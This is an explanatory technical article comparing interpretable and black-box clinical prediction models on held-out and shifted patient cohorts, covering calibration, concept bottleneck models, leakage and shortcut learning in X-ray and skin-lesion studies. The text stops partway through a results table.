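# Interpretable and black-box clinical models on unseen patients: what held-out cohorts show

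## The two kinds of model and the patients they are tested on

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a patient has a disease, or will develop one, from information such as age, blood tests or a scan. Doctors can use the estimate to decide whom to treat, refer or watch more closely. A person can read an interpretable model's structure and follow how it gets from the patient's data to the estimate, but nobody can do this with a black-box model. Both kinds often do worse on patients from a hospital whose data were not used to build them.

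When an interpretable model and a black-box model do equally well at the hospital that built them, one can argue either way about whether the interpretable one will do better elsewhere. A very flexible model can learn patterns peculiar to one hospital, such as those caused by the make of its scanner, that don't hold at other hospitals. A simple model is less able to learn such patterns, but it can still reflect local practices, and it may miss real biology.

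### Five families of model

Logistic regression, the simplest family, multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* (Elayan, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) studies one that predicts whether a patient with this lung disease will survive for five years after diagnosis. Its inputs include age, body mass index, smoking and lung function, and anyone can see from the weights how much each one counts.

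A generalised additive model keeps the addition but replaces each weight with a curve:

log-odds of the outcome = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here the x's are the measurements, each f is the curve for one of them, and the log-odds are a rescaled probability. The curves allow risk to be lowest at a middling heart rate and rise on both sides. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a common version of this model, builds its curves from many small decision trees and can add terms for pairs of measurements. *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission* used an EBM to predict which patients would return to intensive care within three days of leaving. Clinicians can inspect each curve and delete any that makes no medical sense.

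Concept bottleneck models, which mostly work on images, first predict human-readable findings, or concepts, and then compute the diagnosis from those concepts alone. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (Moffett, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) tested IAIA-BL, a breast-mass classifier with this two-step structure, outside its home hospital. A neural network scores the edge of the mass as circumscribed (sharply outlined), indistinct or spiculated (spiky) by comparing it with typical examples from training. A logistic regression turns the scores into a probability of cancer. The first step is still a deep network, and its scores may contain information beyond the named finding, which researchers call leakage.

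The other two families are black boxes. One is the tree ensemble. A short decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions and is easy to read, but an ensemble combines many trees. In a boosted ensemble, each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, used the boosted-tree program XGBoost to predict death in intensive care from 28 routine measurements.

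A deep network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a non-linear function to that sum and passes the result to the next layer. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, mention a network that predicts atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from electrocardiograms with a normal rhythm.

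An interpretable model can be as accurate as a black box at the home hospital, depending on the kind of model and data. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, wrote that logistic regression and single trees are often significantly less accurate than boosted trees and neural networks. But Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that the difference is often insignificant when the data are tables of meaningful measurements. Additive models narrow whatever gap there is. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, found them about as accurate as XGBoost and neural networks on records of pneumonia patients. Equal accuracy is harder to achieve with images, where Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains.

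### Secrecy, complexity and explanations

Rudin calls a model a "black box" if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if its owner keeps it secret. A company could keep a ten-line formula secret, and publishing it would not change its predictions. Only complexity could plausibly affect how well a model performs on new patients, so "black box" here means a model too complicated to comprehend.

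Developers often add a post-hoc explanation to a complex model. The best-known method, SHAP, estimates how much each measurement contributed to a prediction. It runs after the model has made the prediction and doesn't change it, so the model makes the same errors at a new hospital with or without SHAP. The explanation may help somebody notice a problem, though Rudin warns that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%.

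A different approach is to derive a readable model from a black box and use it in the black box's place. *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026) does this with nomograms, charts on which a user adds up points. Because the chart makes its own predictions, it has to be tested separately from the black box.

### Held-out cohorts

A held-out cohort is a group of patients whom the developers keep out of every step of building the model and use only to test it. In an internal test they come from the same source as the training data, often through a random split. Temporal validation uses the same source at a later period. External validation uses another hospital, region or study. (Some authors, among them Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, count temporal validation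 as a form of external validation.)

In the COPD study, Elayan and colleagues fitted their model to 55,593 English patients diagnosed between 2004 and September 2012. For temporal validation, they tested it on 10,907 patients from the same database who were diagnosed later, up to the end of 2014. They then combined temporal and geographic validation by refitting the model without London patients and testing it on 1,492 later patients from London.

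Many models are never externally validated. Of 29 studies in the review *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data*, 14 included an external validation and nine had only an internal test.

### AUROC, accuracy and calibration

AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Accuracy is the share of patients the model classifies correctly at a chosen cut-off. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the outcome.

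Take five invented patients, two of whom die.

| Patient | Outcome | Predicted risk of death | The same risk, halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Died | 80% | 40% |
| 2 | Survived | 45% | 22.5% |
| 3 | Died | 40% | 20% |
| 4 | Survived | 25% | 12.5% |
| 5 | Survived | 10% | 5% |

There are six ways to pair a patient who died with one who survived. The model orders five of them correctly but ranks patient 3 below patient 2, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. With a cut-off of 50%, it flags only patient 1 and classifies four of the five patients correctly, an accuracy of 80%. The predicted risks add up to two deaths, and two patients died, so the model is calibrated on average. If every risk is halved, the order and the AUROC stay the same, but the model predicts one death instead of two. No patient reaches the cut-off, and accuracy falls to 60%.

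Accuracy is also hard to compare between hospitals because it depends on how common the disease is. A model that correctly classifies 90% of sick patients and 70% of healthy ones is 80% accurate where half the patients are sick. Where a tenth are sick, the same model is 72% accurate, while labelling every patient healthy would be 90% accurate. *Mind your prevalence!* warns that comparing such measures across test sets with different disease frequencies can lead to the wrong conclusion.

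### What changes between hospitals

Distribution shift is any difference between the training and test patients that could affect the model's performance. Data from a shifted source are called out-of-distribution (OOD).

Patients may differ between cohorts. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, where the mean age at the nine largest centres ranged from 43 to 56. Such differences in case mix, the make-up of a cohort by characteristics such as age and severity, can change the AUROC even when nothing is wrong with the model, because similar patients are harder to rank. The same paper cites a test of 104 models for cardiovascular disease whose median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in new data. About a third of the fall occurred because the new patients were more alike.

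Measurements may differ between hospitals. At Duke University, where IAIA-BL originated, 63 of the 78 test images came from GE machines; at Emory University, every image came from a Hologic machine. A single radiologist labelled the edges of the masses at Duke, while several did so at Emory. The difference in labelling matters directly for a concept model because its concepts are human judgements. Hospitals also vary in which tests they order and when. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) studied such a shift within one hospital, between weekday and weekend admissions, in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*.

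Measurement can also create a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. Van Calster and colleagues' 2023 paper describes a deep network for hip fractures that had an AUROC of 0.78 on a random internal test set. The AUROC fell to 0.67 when the researchers matched patients with and without a fracture on age, sex and other personal characteristics, and to 0.52, close to chance, when they also matched on scanner and on details such as the priority of the order. The shortcut had raised the AUROC on the random test set because those patients had gone through the same scanners and ordering process as the training patients.

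Disease frequency may differ between the training patients and the test patients. *Prediction of significant prostate cancer in biopsy-naïve men* tested a risk model from Heidelberg, where 46% of the training patients had significant cancer, at a London hospital where 29% did. The paper reports that the model overestimated the risk in London and attributes this mainly to the difference in frequency.

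Finally, the link between patients' test results and their outcomes may change. Lengerich and colleagues compared three sets of intensive-care records spanning three decades at one hospital system. In the oldest set, the risk of death rose sharply as blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney function, went from 20 to 35 mg/dL. In the newer sets the rise was much smaller, probably because treatment had improved.

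Treatment can reverse the apparent effect of a risk factor. Caruana (2017) recalled a project from the 1990s in which a rule-learning program learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthmatics did die less often, because they sought care sooner and doctors treated them aggressively. Lengerich and colleagues found the same effect in data from 1989, where patients with a history of asthma had 20% lower odds of death, and it appeared in every class of model they used. An interpretable model can therefore contain the asthma rule just as a neural network can, but a doctor who inspects the interpretable model can see the rule and remove it.

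The last kind of shift, a change in what a finding means, is the hardest on any model because the old relation is wrong for the new patients, however clearly the model expresses it. If only the mix of patients changes, a model that has captured the relation correctly remains valid. But Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) note in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that a model too simple to fit the true relation may go wrong even then.

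### Keeping the AUROC and losing the calibration

Calibration tends to worsen before ranking does. EuroSCORE predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. The 2023 paper by Van Calster and colleagues also includes data on its performance in 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001 the average predicted risk was 5.6% and actual mortality was 4.1%. By 2011 the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6%, while mortality had fallen to 2.8%. The AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 over the whole period, with no systematic decline.

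Interpretability does not seem to protect against this. The same paper describes models of kidney injury at US veterans' hospitals, including logistic regression, random forests (another tree ensemble) and neural networks. From 2003 to 2012, their AUROC stayed near 0.75, but all the models increasingly overestimated the risk.

Poor calibration can change how many patients are treated. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two British models of cardiovascular risk with almost identical AUROCs, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for a version of the Framingham score. At the usual 20% cut-off, 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 would qualify for treatment under the well-calibrated QRISK2, compared with 206 under the Framingham version, which overestimated risk.

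Lost calibration can often be repaired. In London, the COPD model predicted that 75% of patients would survive and 81% did, though its AUROC held at 0.80. Elayan and colleagues could correct the average prediction by using local outcomes to adjust one constant in the formula. This kind of adjustment can't improve a poor AUROC because it doesn't change how the model ranks patients.

### Dropping less and doing better

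Studies of unseen patients often confuse two questions. One is which model has the smaller drop, meaning its performance on the internal test minus its performance on the held-out cohort. The other is which model performs better at the new site. A small drop doesn't make a model useful, since random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5 at every site and therefore no drop.

Bohlen and colleagues measured both the drop in AUROC and the AUROC at the new hospital when they moved models between intensive-care units in Dresden and Boston. For predicting death, logistic regression had the smallest drop in either direction, a little over 0.06, but the EBM started higher and still had the highest AUROC at the new hospital both times. For breast masses, the black box VGG16, a standard deep network, had both the smaller drop and the higher AUROC at the new hospital. Its AUROC fell from 0.88 at Duke to 0.80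 at Emory, while IAIA-BL's fell from 0.84 to 0.74. Moffett and colleagues had only 103 images from Emory, and the confidence intervals overlap, so that order may be down to chance.

If two models perform equally well on the original patients, the one whose performance drops less on new patients also performs better on them. If the models start at different levels, a hospital choosing between them should care about how well each performs on new patients. The size of the drop is more useful for working out why a model fails, provided the starting figure was sound. The hip-fracture network would probably show a large drop at a hospital with different scanners and routines, but much of its starting figure of 0.78 had little to do with fractures.

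## Why a concept layer changes the way a model fails

Because a concept bottleneck model works in two steps, a doctor can look for the one that went wrong. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the design its name and wrote it as

ŷ = f(g(x))

Here x is the image, g is a deep network that produces a score for each concept, and f turns the scores into the prediction ŷ. The image can affect the prediction only through the scores. For a knee X-ray, g might score bone spurs and joint narrowing, and f would turn those scores into an arthritis grade.

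Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. All three need training images that experts have labelled with both the concepts and the outcome.

- Independent training fits g to predict the concepts from the images, and separately fits f to predict the outcome from the experts' concept labels.
- Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to the scores that g produces, so f can adapt to g's mistakes.
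- Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising (error in the outcome) + λ × (error in the concepts). As λ approaches zero, the concept labels stop mattering and the model becomes an ordinary black box. As λ grows very large, the result approaches sequential training.

### Knee X-rays, and birds on new backgrounds

The medical test used 36,369 knee X-rays and ten concepts that radiologists had graded. The models predicted the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. On the internal test, the root mean square error, a measure of the typical error, was 0.418 for sequential and joint training, 0.435 for independent training and 0.441 for a black box. The concept layer did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the black box.

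Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation from a simplified linear version of the problem. With k concepts, d input measurements, and noise variances σ²_C in the concepts and σ²_Y in the outcome, the concept model's avoidable error, as a share of the black box's, is at most

((k/d)σ²_Y + σ²_C) / (σ²_Y + σ²_C)

when there is plenty of training data. If there are 100 times as many inputs as concepts and the concepts have a tenth of the outcome's noise variance, this comes to a tenth. A few reliable concepts are easier to learn than a noisy outcome.

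Knee arthritis suits a concept model unusually well because radiologists use these same findings to assign the grade. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) reports that, on the same task, the error fell to 0.16 when f, which turns findings into a grade, was given the radiologists' own concept labels. So most of the model's error came from reading the X-ray.

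Koh and colleagues tested what happens when a shortcut breaks, using models that identified 200 bird species from photographs through 112 concepts such as wing colour. For this shift test, they cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background. During training, each species had its own type of background, so all robins might appear against the sky. They then shuffled the backgrounds among the species for the test, so the robins might all appear on grass. They trained new models for this test, so the two columns below come from separate experiments.

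| Model | Species wrong, ordinary photographs | Species wrong, shuffled backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The black box performed best on ordinary photographs and worst on those with shuffled backgrounds. Koh and colleagues attribute the reversal to the concepts that species share. Many species have black wings, so black wings appeared against many backgrounds during training, and the background was a poor predictor of wing colour even though it predicted the species well.

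This test of distribution shift used pictures of birds, not patient data, and the concept models still misidentified the species in nearly half of them. Koh and colleagues call it a "toy experiment" and do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

The advantage of a concept layer also depends on the kind of shift. In tests by Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), reported in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, it gave some protection against misleading backgrounds but almost none against degraded images. They first gave each bird species a background colour that matched it in 80% of training photographs but only 30% of the shifted test photographs. The black box's accuracy fell from 86.9% to 27.7%, and the joint concept model's from 83.6% to 32.9%. When they degraded bird photographs with blur, noise, fog and similar faults, the two models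 performed almost equally, at 63.3% and 63.4%. On similarly degraded images of tumour tissue, the black box stayed slightly ahead, at 38.4% against 37.1%, as it had been on clean images.

### Three ways to fail at a new site

The formula suggests three possible reasons why a concept model does badly at another hospital. g may detect the concepts less accurately there, the link from concepts to diagnosis may have changed, or the concepts may omit information needed for the diagnosis.

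The most likely result of a new scanner is poorer concept detection. Even small losses in accuracy can add up when a diagnosis depends on many concepts at once. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built artificial tasks with known rules, including checking completed Sudoku boards. A board is valid only if all 27 rows, columns and blocks are correct, and each of these is a concept. If g misreads each concept independently with probability ε, the probability of at least one mistake on a board is 1 − (1 − ε)²⁷, which is 24% when ε is 1% and 56% when ε is 3%. When Skirzyński and colleagues lowered the image resolution, each detector became only a few percentage points less accurate, but the share of boards with at least one error rose from a quarter to more than half.

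A change in the link from concepts to diagnosis, like the one for blood urea nitrogen in Lengerich and colleagues' intensive-care records, affects f. The concept layer doesn't protect against this, but it does keep f small enough to inspect and refit.

Omitted information is harder to notice, because a list of concepts can look complete at the home hospital. In another task from Skirzyński and colleagues, models sorted cartoon robots into two types, partly by whether their feet were pointy or flat. One concept model had no "pointy" concept, only concepts for the six particular foot shapes in its training images. 40% of the test robots had feet of some other shape, so the correct value for all six foot concepts was "absent" and the model could not tell pointy from flat. Even after the researchers corrected every concept, it classified only 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of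 the rest. A corrected model with the "pointy" concept scored 91% and 93% on the same two groups. The black box scored 88% overall, which was better than the corrected model without the "pointy" concept but worse than the one with it.

A hospital can find out why its model is failing if its doctors label the concepts for a sample of local patients. Comparing g's scores with these labels measures how well the model detects the concepts. Feeding the labels into f shows how the model would perform if detection were perfect. If it still performs badly, the hospital can refit f to the local labels and outcomes. If refitting restores accuracy, the link between concepts and outcomes had changed. If not, the concepts probably omit something, or the outcome is harder to predict in these patients. The labels can also help repair the model. A black box doesn't allow these comparisons because it has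 no separate concept step.

Doctors can also edit f by hand, but a sensible-looking edit can do damage that appears only when the concept scores become more accurate. In the robot task, having knees was evidence against one of the types, but g detected knees no better than chance. Skirzyński and colleagues imposed a plausible but wrong constraint that knees could never count against that type, which reduced their weight to zero. Accuracy rose because the model now ignored the uninformative knee score. But correcting all the concepts then added only 1 to 2 percentage points, compared with about 8 without the constraint. Similarly, an edit that helps where a finding is hard to see could hurt at a hospital with better images.

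### A worked example of a shortcut

Suppose half the training patients have a disease. A mark left by one hospital's scanner appears in 95% of the sick patients and 5% of the healthy ones. A true sign of the disease appears in 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy. Within each group, the mark and the sign are independent.

A model that can use both the mark and the sign should weigh them by how much each shifts the odds of disease. The mark multiplies the odds by 95/5, or 19, and the sign multiplies them by 80/20, or 4. When the two conflict, the odds favor the mark by 19 to 4, so the best possible model classifies every patient by the mark alone. Its accuracy is 95% at the training hospital, and at any other hospital it equals the proportion of patients there whose mark agrees with their disease status.

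A concept model that uses only the clinical sign is 80% accurate at the site where it was trained. It stays 80% accurate at other sites as long as its concept detector, g, still detects the sign and the sign has the same relationship to the outcome.

| Mark's agreement with the disease at the new hospital | Black box | Concept model, no leakage | Concept model, leakage in half the patients | Concept model, no leakage, sign blurred |
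|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 80% | 85% | 65% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 65% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 65% | 65% |
| 5% | 5% | 80% | 42.5% | 65% |

The two models do equally well if the mark agrees with the disease in 80% of patients at the new hospital. Above 80%, the black box does better, even though its accuracy has dropped and the concept model's has not. At 50%, the mark is useless for predicting the disease. At 5%, it indicates the wrong diagnosis for almost every patient. Researchers have since created this kind of reversal on purpose with chest X-rays and skin lesions.

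If the concept score also leaks information about the mark, f can use the mark as well as the sign. With a complete leak, the concept model behaves just like the black box on both internal and external tests. If the leak determines the prediction for a random half of the patients, accuracy lies midway between that of the black box and that of the leak-free concept model. On an internal test this is 87.5%, which is higher than the leak-free model's accuracy, so anyone comparing the two concept models on that test would choose the leaky one.

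The last column is for a new scanner that blurs the image, so g misreads the sign in a quarter of patients. Accuracy falls to 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65%, and so does the break-even point. A black box that relies on a shortcut now does better wherever the shortcut still holds in more than 65% of patients.

The black box would look less bad by AUROC than by accuracy. Where the mark's agreement is 50%, the black box is no more accurate than a coin toss, but its AUROC is 0.65 because the sign still helps to rank patients who have the same mark. The concept model's AUROC is 0.80.

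Real networks rely on shortcuts only partly. In the test with shuffled backgrounds, a model that used only the background would have misclassified almost every bird, but Koh and colleagues' black box classified 37% correctly.

### How information leaks through a concept score

Leakage is possible because a concept score is usually a number between 0 and 1 rather than a yes or no. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez imagine a model that must tell cats from dogs using only the concepts "fur" and "tail". Both animals have both, so the presence of these features can't distinguish them. But if g scores cats slightly higher on fur than on tail, and dogs the other way round, f can separate them by comparing the two scores. The scores still correctly indicate that each animal has fur and a tail. Similarly, scores for fluid around the lungs could be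 correctly high but slightly higher on images from one scanner.

Margeloiu and colleagues found strong evidence of leakage when they trained models with a single concept each on the knee X-rays. A predictor given only the true value of one concept had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained single-concept models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 of the joint model with all ten concepts, so the single score evidently encoded much more than the concept it was named for. Independently trained models had errors of 0.58 to 0.79, about the same as the predictors given true concept values.

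Joint training rewards g for putting information about the outcome into the scores, but such information can leak even when g is trained first. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained g to score handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using images that contained no 4s or 5s. They then trained f to tell odd digits from even ones using those scores. The true concept labels were "no" for every image, so they could give only 50% accuracy, but f reached 69%. A score reflects how close an image is to the boundary between yes and no, which gives f information about the image even when the answer is always no.

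Leakage grows when a concept is missing. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' tests, the outcome depended on three concepts, but the model had only two. Predicting the outcome from the true values of those two gave an AUROC of 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, so its two concept scores must also have carried information about the third concept.

An obvious way to stop the leak is to pass f only a yes or no for each concept. Havasi and colleagues tried this on intensive-care records from 17,289 patients, predicting an early warning score from 22 concepts such as "severe fever". Their best yes-or-no model, which predicts each concept using the earlier ones, was 48.5% accurate, against 48.0% for the best leaky model. But the concepts contained everything needed to work out the score, so leaked information could add little.

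When the list of concepts is incomplete, preventing leakage can greatly reduce accuracy. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) trained bird classifiers with only 22 concepts. A model with an extra channel for other information was 73.3% accurate, while a leak-free model was 47.6% accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary when concepts are incomplete, and that suitable training can keep a leaky model responsive to experts' corrections. These results come from ordinary test images. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern and does not try to disprove it. Shortcuts are the main concern for a hospital adopting a model developed elsewhere, because the channel that makes up for missing concepts at the original site can also carry scanner-specific features.

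Leakage can also make corrections less effective when the images change. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, added noise to bird photographs and then replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones. Once they had replaced every concept, a plain concept model was as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones. A model with richer concept representations, which let extra information through, remained significantly worse on the noisy images. The correction left this extra information in place, even though the noise had distorted it. Their design, MixCEM, reduces the extra information when g is unsure of a concept. That should help with a noisy scan but may not help with a scanner mark that leaves g as confident as before.

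Skirzyński and colleagues tested for leakage without new concept labels by rounding each concept score to the model's own yes-or-no answer, which left those answers unchanged. In models whose concepts had been chosen or labelled by software instead of people, accuracy fell by about as much as when they inserted the correct answers. For one plain concept model, inserting all the correct answers cut accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. A large fall after rounding suggests that the final prediction depends on something other than the concepts. A small fall is not a concern, because rounding also discards genuine doubt about a concept.

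### Concepts guessed from the diagnosis

A concept model can also fail without leakage if g learns to infer a concept from features that usually appear with it. In the worked example, the scanner's mark and the true sign agree in 77% of the training patients (0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20). A detector that used only the mark would therefore be right about the sign 77% of the time in the training setting, but would fail in settings where the mark is no longer informative. Koh and colleagues' bird model had some protection because many species shared each concept. With a single disease there is less sharing, and a sign that is common among the sick will mostly appear alongside any shortcut for the disease.

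*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tested whether concept detectors respond to the concept itself. It used 38,400 realistic generated images of birds with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. An independently trained concept model was 95.9% accurate on these attributes in ordinary photographs. On the altered birds, it detected the new attribute only 40.8% of the time and still predicted the old one 48% of the time. A jointly trained model detected the new attribute 34.3% of the time, and the best model tested did so 45.7% of the time. People identified it 94% of the time, so the images were clear enough.

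Bader and colleagues conclude that the models infer the concepts from the species. The usual training labels encourage this, because they give every bird of a species the same attributes. But models trained on labels for each photograph did no better, detecting 32.8% of the new attributes with independent training and 27.1% with joint training.

Synthetic birds are very different from patients, and a medical detector with case-by-case labels might do better. Still, the bird test shows that high concept accuracy on internal test data is weak evidence that g has learned to detect the concepts. A detector that recognised the typical look of a cancer could score well on "spiky edge" because most cancers in the training data had one. It would then be wrong about unusual patients, whose findings a doctor would most want to check.

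### A concept layer that carries too little

The opposite fault to leakage appears in a study of heart ultrasound. Han and Kim (2026), in *Loss Invariance Determines What Concept Layers Encode*, predicted the ejection fraction, the percentage of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber expels with each beat. Their two concepts were the chamber's volume when full and its volume after contracting, and f was plain arithmetic:

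ejection fraction = 100 × (full volume − contracted volume) / full volume

The two volumes are all the information this formula needs, and no other information can bypass the concepts to affect the answer. The formula is also true by definition at every hospital, so any error must come from g.

Han and Kim first trained the model on the ejection fraction alone. On 1,276 held-out ultrasound studies from the same dataset, its average error was 6.89 percentage points, about the same as the 7.13 points for a network that predicted the fraction directly. But its volume estimates were meaningless. The real full volumes averaged 92 mL and varied widely, while the model's estimates all fell between 1.6 and 2.0 mL.

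This happens because the ejection fraction depends only on the ratio of the two volumes. Volumes of 100 and 40 mL give an ejection fraction of 60%, and so do volumes of 2 and 0.8 mL, so training on the ejection fraction alone cannot teach the model the right scale. When Han and Kim also trained it on the measured volumes in millilitres, the average error in the full volume fell from 89.8 to 25.8 mL, and the error in the ejection fraction rose by only 0.4 percentage points.

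The study did not test the model on patients from another hospital, but a failure there would be harder to diagnose and correct because the predicted volumes lack a true scale. A doctor could not compare them with measured volumes to find out which was wrong. Correcting only one would make the ejection fraction less accurate. For example, with a true full volume of 100 mL and a predicted contracted volume of 0.8 mL, the formula gives an ejection fraction of 99.2%.

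## Chest X-rays and skin lesions with the shortcut reversed

Studies of pneumonia detectors gave early evidence that a deep network can learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1% of the NIH images. The network had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from both sources combined, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai and 0.733 on those from NIH. Much of the combined figure came from telling the two hospitals apart. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the X-rays, gave an AUROC of 0.861.

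A second network recognised the hospital in more than 99.9% of the images from these two sources. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray helped, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Zech and colleagues then varied the strength of this shortcut. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate in the training data, the AUROC was 0.739 on the internal test and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, the internal AUROC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUROC fell to 0.641. The Indiana figures are rough because that set had only 39 cases of pneumonia.

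Early detectors of COVID-19 had an even stronger shortcut, because their developers often took the positive X-rays from one collection and the negative ones from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such models and found that they lost half their performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Swapping the left and right markers between a positive and a negative image shifted the predictions. Simpler models lost just as much, including a logistic regression fitted to the features of a pretrained network. The regression itself is readable, but that doesn't help if the features already contain the shortcut.

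Some collections don't have this fault. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open collection that computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals curated. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a newer, general model for images and text that still relied partly on "wiring", such as pacemaker wires and ECG leads, to tell abnormal chest X-rays from normal ones.

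### How KnoBo uses medical text

In *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent shortcuts with KnoBo, a concept bottleneck model. Medical text determines which concepts KnoBo uses, how it learns to detect them, and whether each should count for or against a diagnosis.

To choose the concepts, Yang and colleagues give the language model GPT-4 passages about each diagnosis from 5.5 million biomedical articles in PubMed. GPT-4 turns them into yes-or-no questions about visible findings, such as whether there is ground-glass opacity (a hazy patch in the lung). The questions may not name the diagnosis. Each new question serves as a search query for more passages, until there are about 200 questions. Yang and colleagues then keep the 150 that their detectors answer most accurately.

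To train the detectors, a smaller language model reads 2,000 radiology reports for each question and judges whether the report implies a yes. Its answers become labels for the matching X-rays. The detector for concept c is a logistic regression,

g_c(x) = σ(w_c · x)

Here x is the features that a pretrained vision transformer (ViT), a type of deep network, extracts from the image, w_c is the concept's weights, and σ converts the total into a probability. The X-rays and reports come from a separate collection, MIMIC-CXR, so a shortcut found only in the diagnostic training data can't affect the detectors. Skin lesions had no such reports, so a version of GPT-4 that accepts images wrote descriptions of 56,590 of them.

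The last step adds up the concept probabilities, with a weight W_yc for each diagnosis y and concept c:

score for y = Σ_c W_yc g_c(x)

Yang and colleagues fit these weights to the diagnostic training data by minimising

prediction error + (1/NK) Σ_y Σ_c |tanh(W_yc) − P_yc|

where N is the number of diagnoses and K the number of concepts. A language model sets P_yc to +1 if the finding should favour the diagnosis and to −1 if it should count against it. The function tanh squeezes each weight into the range from −1 to 1. If P_yc is +1, a weight of −1 adds 1.76 to the sum, a weight of 0 adds 1 and a weight of +1 adds 0.24. The penalty is therefore largest for weights that contradict medical knowledge, but it also pushes the others away from zero. There is no setting for a finding that has no bearing on the diagnosis.

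Yang and colleagues suggest that black boxes fail on medical images because the design of vision networks suits photographs. They fitted linear classifiers to the output of untrained networks. With an untrained ViT, the classifiers reached 30.7% accuracy on photographs, compared with 16.0% for raw pixels, but on X-rays they reached 50.6%, compared with 53.2% for pixels. This doesn't fully explain the failures below, because all the networks tested there had already trained on large sets of medical images.

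### Ten tests with a reversed link

In each test, the model chooses between two diagnoses, each tied to one group of patients in the training data. In the sex test, for example, every training X-ray of a collapsed lung might come from a man and every one of fluid around the lungs from a woman. The OOD test images reverse this pairing. A model that recognised only the patient's sex would score 100% on images with the original pairing and 0% on images with the reversed one. Guessing gives 50% on both because the two diagnoses are equally common.

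The other four X-ray tests use age (30 or under against 60 or over), position (standing against lying down), race (White against Black) and source dataset (NIH against CheXpert). The five skin tests involve classifying a lesion as benign or malignant, and they tie that label to sex, age, place on the body, skin colour or hospital (Barcelona or Vienna).

Yang and colleagues compared KnoBo with six other models. Three are ordinary black boxes. Two of these, a ViT and the older DenseNet, are fully retrained for each test. The third, a linear probe, fits a linear classifier to the fixed features of the pretrained ViT. The fourth model, LSL, retrains the ViT on the concept labels used to train KnoBo's detectors, then fits a linear classifier to its features. It therefore uses the knowledge from the reports but has no bottleneck.

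The remaining two are concept models. PCBM-h uses KnoBo's list of concepts but adds a black-box part that can correct the prediction. LaBo uses each test's training data to pick the concepts for that test, and scores each concept by how well the image matches its wording.

The table gives average accuracy as a percentage. The "ordinary" columns come from ten other datasets, five of each type, which Yang and colleagues split at random without building in any link.

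| Model | X-ray, original link | X-ray, reversed link | X-ray, ordinary | Skin, original link | Skin, reversed link | Skin, ordinary |
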